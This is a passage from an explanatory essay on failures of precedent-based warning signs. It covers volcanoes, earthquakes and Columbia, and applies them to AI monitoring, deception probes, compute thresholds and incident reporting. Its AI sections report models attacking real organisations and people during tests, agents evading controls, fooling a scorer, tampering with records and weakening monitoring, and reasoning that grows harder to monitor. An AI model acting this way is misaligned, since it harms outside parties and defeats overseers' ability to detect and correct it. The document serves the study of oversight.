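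Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

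A monitor might let a real attack pass because the model wrote "these people are simulated" in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less trust if the model suspects a test, because the model may be waiting until it can misbehave successfully, or may merely have learned that tests reward caution.

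### Deception detectors and unfamiliar lies

If models stop writing down their intentions, researchers can look for deception inside the model instead. A common tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal values by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as a sign of deception. Researchers set the weights using examples in which they know whether the model was honest, so a probe relies almost entirely on precedent. The important question is whether it also detects lies unlike those examples.

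In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes trained on simple material, such as answers a model gave when told to be honest or dishonest, could detect deception in more realistic cases. In these cases, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe scored a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one 96–99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

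Probes trained on unrelated examples of dishonesty also worked in a game. In *Among Us* (2025), Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had models play the game of that name, in which impostors lie to the other players, and the probes scored above 0.95.

*Liars' Bench* (2025), a broader benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, gave worse results. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four openly available models, in seven datasets. The lies vary in the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief they concern. Kretschmar and colleagues tested three detection methods, some that read only the text and some that used the model's internal values. The methods systematically failed on certain types of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the transcript alone.

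These results are compatible. In the insider trading case, the transcript contains both what the model knew and what it told its manager, which is enough to reveal the lie. A detector can work on a new scenario and still depend on that kind of evidence. *Liars' Bench* removed this evidence in its hardest cases, which are also the cases where an overseer would most need a detector. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so successful detection in them is limited evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

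Even a detector that carries over well would be hard to use alone. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 1,094 alarms in 100,000 responses, of which only 95 will be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought their probes did not yet perform well enough for a robust defence.

### What reading the reasoning still catches

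AISI still considers it useful to monitor models' written reasoning, especially for misbehaviour that is difficult to hide or that requires long reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace this monitoring. However, AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

Evidence from GPT-6 Astra partly supports both judgements. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Yet when OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. The evaluator METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with the reasoning itself. As with the July break-in, this evidence covers only the attempts that somebody found.

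Long reasoning is also not always safer to rely on. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* varied how much four openly available models needed their written reasoning to reach an answer, and found that monitoring could fail at all three levels of need tested. A model that has to write something down may still write it in a form that a monitor misinterprets.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write informative reasoning made their behaviour easier to predict, whether or not their reasoning had previously become less informative. The paper says that further work must establish whether the gains last through later training. This training rewards a model for revealing what it will do, whereas Google's accidental penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts.

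Other researchers propose checking whether the indicator itself is getting worse. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed for the answer. These scores could give early warning that reasoning is becoming unreadable or incomplete, but they do not test whether it is truthful, and a model could write a clear and complete argument that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

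*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, each with its own indicator. If several indicators signal a problem at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Its authors are fairly confident in the list because every type of failure they found in the literature breaks at least one condition, but this check covers only failures that researchers have already described.

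## Compute and capability thresholds in AI laws and company policies

A company has to know which laws apply to a model before training it, when the model has not yet produced any written reasoning to read. Lawmakers in the European Union and California chose training compute as an indicator because a company can calculate it in advance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

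### How training compute became a legal threshold

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations.

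The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must normally assess and reduce any large-scale risks the models pose. When negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the strongest models of the time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10²⁶ operations, so Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU threshold but not California's. According to the National Law Review, SB 53's most demanding duties apply to developers of models above its threshold that have annual revenues above $500 million.

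Lawmakers used compute as a proxy for danger because more capable models had required more of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, gives this reasoning in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), but warns that better algorithms might make dangerous systems possible with less compute than people had believed. A compute threshold therefore relies on precedent much as the Parkfield alert did, though the precedent is a trend in capability rather than a past disaster.

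### Frontier models below the line

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

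The figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion. One commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under SB 53. But the law requires transparency reports and reports of serious incidents only for "frontier models", those above the compute threshold, so a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt from both requirements even if it advanced the frontier.

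Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Researchers measure this kind of progress by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues estimated a roughly threefold yearly gain in 2024, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and a later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), was about sixfold. If the yearly gain is *g*, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations will after *t* years take

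*C*(*t*) = 10²⁶ / *g*^*t*

| Years since the threshold was right | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would need only 10²⁵, Europe's threshold, after about 15 months. Kaplan's article appeared 14 months after SB 53 became law. These rates are averages, and the gain differs between tasks and may be smaller for small models. The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

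By the end of 2026, strong models that stayed below the compute threshold were a more pressing problem than the one some lawyers had expected. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) suggested that more and more models could cross the threshold as computing improved, bringing in developers the law was never meant to cover. That may still happen, since a company can use a great deal of compute on a mediocre model.

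Compute is still a useful indicator, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with more compute can run more experiments and apply each improved algorithm at a larger scale. A very large training run is therefore still a good reason to examine a model closely, but a smaller run is no longer a good reason to skip that examination.

### Compute as a first filter

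Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that nobody has found another measure that works as early. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires officials who recommend changes to SB 53's definitions to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. In a September 2026 post quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic similarly called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

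The Frontier Model Forum recommends using compute at most as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer study. This is a fair defence of compute thresholds if someone can also examine models that fall below them. The AI Act allows the European Commission to do this and to designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

California has no equivalent. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators met opponents' concerns by excluding every model below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature will have to act on its advice for them to change. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold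 that was right at one review would be six times too high by the next.

The same weakness affects proposals for international agreements. backslashN worries that plans to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters assume that smaller clusters cannot produce dangerous models, which may no longer be true.

Kaplan's article was mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity described in the previous section. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used, so a better algorithm would not let a model stay under the limit. But it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that Epoch AI links to the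 recent acceleration.

### What the companies test for

AI companies rely more on capability thresholds, which require them to test the model itself. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can ask novices to attempt a harmless imitation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

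The table describes three companies' policies. The OpenAI entry covers the April 2025 version, and the Google DeepMind entry covers the September 2025 version. OpenAI has since planned to rewrite its policy because of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Company | Main abilities with thresholds | Margin before the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping to make chemical and biological weapons, automating AI research | An early warning threshold for automated research | Stronger safeguards, and a published argument about the remaining risk |
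| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No fixed margin, but it may apply safeguards before it is sure | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automating AI research | An alert set to go off before the threshold could be reached between two rounds of tests | A response plan, tighter security and a review of safeguards before release |

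Companies have sometimes strengthened safeguards before they were certain that a model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for weapons. Two months later OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, without definite proof that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company that acts when it cannot rule out danger depends less on recognising signs that resemble those before past incidents.

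These thresholds mostly come from reasoning about how harm could happen. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. Through such reasoning, companies had set thresholds for biological weapons by 2023, before anyone had reported a serious attempt to make one with AI. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) later cited several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI for this purpose.

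OpenAI's policy explicitly distinguishes models that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, which it rates "High", from models that could open routes that have never existed before, which it rates "Critical". With the "Critical" definitions, OpenAI tries to look beyond precedent, but it tracks a risk this way only if it can measure it. The 2025 version set no thresholds for long-range autonomy or the undermining of safeguards, and left both as subjects for research. Those abilities mattered most in July 2026, when agents spent days evading controls during a test of their hacking skills.

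All three policies also focus on what a single model can do, so a company can find that each model is below every threshold and still be surprised by what hundreds of copies do together.

### When the tests run out

Testers also rely on past experience when they decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for METR to find one. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the trend set by earlier models.

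This judgement was reasonable, but it gives the least protection against a sudden jump. If a model departs from the trend in an ability that the tests can no longer measure, its results will look much like those of a model on the trend. METR did not rely on the trend alone. It also had some evidence from Anthropic, and it had watched Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research.

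For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. More benchmarks make testers less likely to overlook a known ability, but the benchmarks help much less if models reach the top score on all of them.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, published early in 2026, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision about that model but warned that the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next generation. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

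By the autumn, reviewers disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is supposed to settle in advance when people will act. If experts with access to a company's private data cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it, the company still has to make a judgement under pressure, as the officials at Mount Ontake did.

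Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Apollo's "precursory capabilities"

One response is to set more thresholds at earlier points. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that companies break each dangerous ability into the smaller skills a model must have first. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, calls these "but for" skills because the harmful action would be impossible without them. It arranges them in zones that lead from basic skills to "red lines". Developers would tell government institutes as soon as they found a model with one of these skills, and each zone could trigger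 its own safeguards.

In principle, a skill that the harm requires is a stronger indicator than one taken from a past incident. Foreshocks came before two Parkfield earthquakes, but an earthquake can happen without one. If a skill really is necessary, a model that lacks it cannot cause the harm by any route, so its absence is good evidence of safety. Grabo's indicators based on ammunition and supply had the same advantage.

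It is hard to know which skills are necessary. People usually learn easier things first, and a list of steps is likely to follow the path a person would take, but AI abilities are less orderly. Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, yet still misread instructions. A model might also make up for a missing skill by using a tool, persuading a person or working with other agents. In the July break-in, agents used a message board to share what they found, so no single agent needed every skill.

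Even if precursory skills appear in the expected order before a dangerous ability, a company may not have time to respond. If the last precursor appears two months before the dangerous ability and the company tests every six months, a test will fall between them only about one time in three. Some abilities have arrived quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

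Apollo's proposal would still improve on a single distant threshold, provided that people treat its list of precursory skills as incomplete. If a model shows one of these skills, that is worth acting on even if the skills turn out to emerge in a different order than expected. The assumption about order matters mainly when people relax because a model has not yet shown a listed skill.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

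A capability threshold does not measure how likely a model is to misuse its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses that risk by arguing that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had not been. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

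The report relies directly on precedent for one of its supporting claims, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe unknown misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Other evidence comes from how Anthropic trained the current models, from tests of those models, and from experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The report also lists among its limitations the chance that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would make earlier models a poor guide.

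In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presented METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. METR attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

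This doubt matters more than the agreement about the rating. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the risk is really high, and that the methods would still produce a rating of "low" in 60% of such cases, compared with 95% of cases in which the risk is low. After a rating of "low", the chance that the risk is high is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

With these invented numbers, the rating would have removed only about a third of the original concern. A conclusion can be correct even when the method used to reach it would often have given the same answer if that conclusion were false. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the reassurance will also weaken with each stronger model, even if nothing else changes.

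METR's review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What companies have to report

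Incident reports could correct these judgements if companies report the right events. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the parameters that make up the model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real harm. The law limits this term to a few routes, such as help with weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
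- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception does not count.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The first three categories of incident require harm to have already happened, so only the one about deception can cover a near miss.

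The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so under this wording it would count only if the agents' attempts to fool a scorer amounted to deceiving OpenAI and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either side. If the model had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in at all.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers more kinds of event. Its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

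| Type of incident | Deadline after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A break-in at another company fits these categories more easily, because the European list includes cybersecurity breaches without requiring an injury. Other unfamiliar events would be hard to place under either set of rules. For example, in May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes but had not yet attacked another company. A model whose reasoning gradually stops mentioning its shortcuts causes no incident on any particular day. Neither does slow psychological harm, and Gomez and colleagues found that existing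 definitions fit it poorly.

Companies also have to find an incident before they can report it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its own models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth only while gathering material for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

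In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Nobody had designed these tests to detect attacks on real organisations, because such attacks were supposed to be impossible.

A narrow definition can also affect later laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that will inform future policy. If companies report only the harms that legislators already had in mind, those harms will dominate the evidence for the next law. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public will see little of this evidence.

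California may soon widen the rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for broader incident reporting and a power to order the shutdown of dangerous models. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests. The state also proposes a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Nobody has reported such an incident, so this proposal depends on reasoning about what could happen next.

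## What the cases have in common and where they differ

California's proposal to limit self-improving AI concerns a danger that nobody has yet reported. In most of the other cases, people watched for signs taken from a few past events, and the next event developed differently. The table compares eight of these cases.

| Case | What people watched | Precedent | What was different | Another usable signal? |
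|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkfield, 2004 | Foreshocks, slow slip | Earthquakes of 1934 and 1966 | No detectable precursor | None found |
| Mount Ontake, 2014 | Earthquakes, tremor, swelling | Eruption of 2007 | Fewer earthquakes, no early tremor | Yes, the earthquake count |
| Sunda Strait, 2018 | Strong earthquakes | Tsunami of 2004 | A volcano's flank collapsed | Sea level, but no gauge was close enough |
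| Flu, 2009 | 45 Google searches | Flu seasons from 2003 | New virus, in spring | Yes, emergency department visits |
| Israel, 1973 | Egyptian air power | War of 1967 | Ground attack across the canal | Yes, the troops at the canal |
| Israel, 2023 | Mainly rockets and tunnels | Earlier rounds of fighting | Mass raid over the border | Yes, the attack plan and the SIM cards |
| Google's training run, 2026 | Words about hacking in the reasoning | Models that wrote about their shortcuts | The model mentioned fewer of them | Yes, features of the solutions |
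| Compute thresholds, 2026 | Training compute | Models of 2023 | Strong models needed less compute | Yes, tests of the finished model |

The table omits the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI's staff received an alert beforehand and failed mainly in how they responded to it.

The designers of these indicators often had only one or two events to learn from. At Parkfield and in the Sunda Strait, older records already contradicted the pattern, but the designers relied on more recent events.

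### Five ways a pattern can break

The cases differ in why the old signs failed:

- The sign was absent. At Parkfield, the expected section of the fault broke in an earthquake of the expected size, but without the foreshock.
- The sign was weaker. Ontake's earthquakes passed the official threshold but looked mild beside those of 2007.
- The cause was different. A landslide started the Sunda Strait tsunami, so an earthquake detector had almost nothing to detect.
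- Conditions had shifted. People searched differently in the spring of 2009 than in an ordinary winter. Better algorithms likewise weakened the link between compute and ability, and a training penalty changed what Google's model wrote.
- An opponent chose otherwise. Egypt and Hamas planned attacks that avoided what Israel was best prepared for.

These kinds overlap, since the 2009 flu was also a new virus, but they help show when a longer record would be useful. More earthquakes at Parkfield would have shown how often the foreshock failed to appear. More ordinary winters would only have made Google's engineers more confident in a model that had never been tested in a pandemic. Against an opponent, a longer record can even do harm, because each Egyptian exercise that ended peacefully made the next build-up look more harmless.

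### Columbia and the foam that had done no serious harm

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 was a different kind of failure, because the precursor did repeat and people saw it. Pieces of insulating foam often broke off the shuttles' external fuel tanks during launch. On 16 January, a large piece hit *Columbia*'s left wing about 82 seconds after launch and broke through its heat protection. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air entered the wing and melted its structure. All seven astronauts died.

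The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to accept foam strikes. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed dangerous debris, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles after the first flight in 1981. But shuttles kept landing safely, and managers came to call the strikes "in-family", meaning a known problem they believed they understood, and treated the damage mainly as a maintenance job.

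In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the tank's left bipod ramp and damaged one of the boosters. At a review that month, managers agreed that the next shuttle could fly. One argument on the slides was that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights, including three on which a bipod ramp was known to have lost foam.

The figure of 112 made this evidence look much stronger than it was. Flights that shed only small pieces are little evidence of what a large piece would do, so only the three flights that shed large ones were relevant. If a large piece had a 30% chance of destroying the shuttle, the shuttle would still survive three in a row about 34% of the time. Investigators later counted six such losses before *Columbia*'s last launch, two of which went unnoticed at the time. At the same risk, the shuttle would survive all six about 12% of the time.

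NASA had also had a much closer call in 1988, when debris from a booster left 707 marks on the shuttle *Atlantis* and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said the heat might have burned through without it. NASA changed the booster's coating and closed the matter. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers often fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan adds that faults turned up on every mission, so foam did not look like the danger signal it later seemed to be.

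Past experience misled NASA again while *Columbia* was in orbit. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which predicted that the foam would cut deeper than the thickness of the tiles. They discounted this result partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests. But those tests had used pieces of no more than 3 cubic inches, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the foam was 400 times larger. Managers decided not to request pictures of the wing, although engineers wanted them.

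The 2007 eruption at Ontake was also a poor guide to the consequences of a later one, because it was tiny. People can correctly expect a warning sign to recur and still be wrong about what will follow.

### Why surprises look unprecedented

Anyone who studies only surprises sees a biased sample of dangers. If indicators based on past incidents work, they catch most dangers that resemble those incidents, so those dangers do not become surprises.

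Suppose that 80 of every 100 dangers resemble past ones and 20 do not, and that the indicators catch 95% of the familiar dangers and 25% of the new ones. They would miss 4 familiar dangers and 15 new ones. New dangers would then make up 79% of the misses, although they are only 20% of all dangers. The table shows what happens if the indicators are better or worse at catching familiar dangers.

| Share of familiar dangers caught | Familiar dangers missed | New dangers missed | Share of surprises that are new |
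|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| 80% | 16 | 15 | 48% |
| 95% | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 15 | 95% |

As the indicators improve, surprises become rarer and a larger share of them are new. A run of unprecedented disasters is therefore poor evidence that precedent-based indicators are useless, because we would see the same run if they worked well. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on engineering safety, discusses such accidents, in which rare combinations of events defeat well-tested and well-analysed systems. But the indicators miss all 15 new dangers in every row, however well they catch familiar ones.

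A serious objection to the comparison above is that the cases are well known because the warnings failed, so they cannot be a fair sample. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* illustrates this problem with a diagram in which four of five chosen successes share a feature. Only six of all 17 successes have it, and when failures are included, the feature occurs more often with failure than with success. Someone who saw only the five chosen successes would wrongly associate the feature with success.

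For the same reason, the share of surprises that were unprecedented does not reveal the share of dangers that were new. If only 5 of every 100 dangers were new, and the indicators caught none of those but 98.6% of the rest, 79% of surprises would still be unprecedented. That is a quarter of the share of new dangers in the first example, but a historian who looked only at the surprises could not tell the difference.

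### Pinatubo, where the warning worked

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, is a successful case to compare with these failures. It erupted on 15 June 1991 after about 500 quiet years, in one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century. Scientists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology and the USGS had warned people in time. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues write in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that more than 60,000 people fled before the most violent phase, and that more than 20,000 of them would certainly have died otherwise. Estimates of the number killed range from about 200 to 800.

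The scientists relied heavily on past eruptions to judge how big the next would be. Every earlier eruption they could identify from old deposits had been big, so they told officials that another would almost certainly be big too. They drew a hazard map by combining the areas those deposits covered. The flows of hot ash and gas in June covered very nearly the area they had marked.

The scientists at Pinatubo had no record of earlier warning signs to guide them. Nobody had monitored the volcano before its previous eruptions, and Newhall points out in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (2021) that no eruption as large as the one that followed had happened anywhere since modern monitoring began. The team therefore worked out what each possible cause of the unrest should produce. Movement on an ordinary fault would release little or no sulphur dioxide, and underground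 hot water alone would release very little. On 13 May the scientists measured about 500 tonnes of the gas a day, and when the amount rose tenfold over the next two weeks, they concluded that magma was rising.

On 19 May, an overseas colleague who had analysed the early earthquake records advised that the earthquakes resembled many swarms caused by faults near other volcanoes and were not very dangerous in themselves. The team set this advice aside because it had the gas measurements, which the colleague had not used.

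Gas emissions at Pinatubo then suddenly dropped. The team there considered the drop ominous, whereas officials at Ontake took missing signs as reassurance. On 5 June the Pinatubo team raised the alert to level 3, citing the drop along with more earthquakes and ash. Newhall writes that the drop puzzled the team and that they could have taken it to mean the magma had stalled.

The Pinatubo team's alert scheme also reduced the risk of lowering the alert too soon. Many volcanoes go quiet shortly before they erupt, so officials had to wait a week after unrest weakened before going from level 4 to level 3. The scientists had adapted the scheme from ones used in Papua New Guinea, Alaska and California. They still used precedent, but they drew it from many volcanoes and did not require Pinatubo to repeat the signs of any one eruption.

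Their use of the past had limits. A typhoon soaked the falling ash, and about 180 people died when roofs collapsed under the wet ash. The hazard map had included ash, but Punongbayan and colleagues admit they had treated it more as a nuisance than a deadly hazard. Later fieldwork also showed that their "worst case" was too small, because at least two prehistoric eruptions had been several times larger than the 1991 eruption.

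Luck also helped at Pinatubo. In Live Science's *Pinatubo*, Rick Hoblitt, one of the USGS scientists, says the pace of events was "just about right for people to react to it". The scientists raised the alert to its highest level on 9 June because of a mistaken sighting, which gave people more time to leave. On 12 June, spectacular smaller eruptions in clear weather convinced most remaining sceptics. Pinatubo was also chosen as a case because the warning succeeded, so it cannot show that the same approach would usually work.

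### How often does precedent fail?

Some studies of volcanoes cover successful warnings as well as failed ones. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) covers 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. Officials raised the alert before the eruption and kept it raised in only 19% of cases. They raised it too late in 39% and did not raise it at all in another 39%.

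These figures do not mean that precedent failed in four out of five cases, because many of the volcanoes had few instruments and officials sometimes hesitate to act even when they have good data. In *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018) show how much instruments matter. From 1989 to 2017, warnings preceded only 2 of 32 eruptions at Alaskan volcanoes without a working local seismometer network.

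Among volcanoes with such a network, warnings came before all four magmatic eruptions that followed more than 15 quiet years, but before only 3 of 16 eruptions at volcanoes that erupted more often. Scientists had more recent eruptions to learn from at the frequently active volcanoes, but these were still harder to forecast because they often erupt without detectable signs.

There is also good evidence that past patterns can help forecast eruptions. In 2000, scientists in Iceland recognised earthquakes at the volcano Hekla that resembled those before an earlier eruption, and notified the authorities about 40 minutes before the volcano erupted, according to the National Academies' *Forecasting Eruptions* (2017). EARTH Magazine's *Seismic patterns help forecast eruptions from quiet stratovolcanoes* describes research that found four common stages of earthquake activity before most of the eruptions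 studied at long-quiet volcanoes. That finding concerns sensitivity, the share of eruptions that the pattern precedes. To know how far to trust the pattern as an alarm, scientists would also need to know how often it appears without an eruption.

To find out how often precedent fails as a guide, researchers would need a list of all the dangers in some field, including those that people caught. They would also have to judge whether each danger resembled earlier ones before learning whether the warning had worked. That is hard because the resemblance depends on how the events are described. The 2004 Parkfield earthquake had no large foreshock, which made it unlike the 1966 earthquake but like those of 1901 and 1922. Each element of the Hugging Face break-in had happened before, but hundreds of cooperating agents had never carried out a break-in together.

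The cases therefore show that the absence of a warning sometimes misleads people and how this happens, but not how often it happens with either natural hazards or AI.

### Where AI is similar and where it differs

AI systems share something with each of these cases, but the differences affect how far the lessons apply.

| Case | How AI is similar | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Parkfield | There are few serious incidents to learn from | Developers can run the same model thousands of times |
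| Mount Ontake | People may let missing signs outweigh a worrying one | Testers can repeat a situation to see which signs matter |
| Sunda Strait | Harm can take a route nobody monitors, such as agents working together | Developers can recreate a suspected route in a test |
| Google Flu Trends | The link between an indicator and a danger can change | Developers make many of the changes themselves, so they know when to check again |
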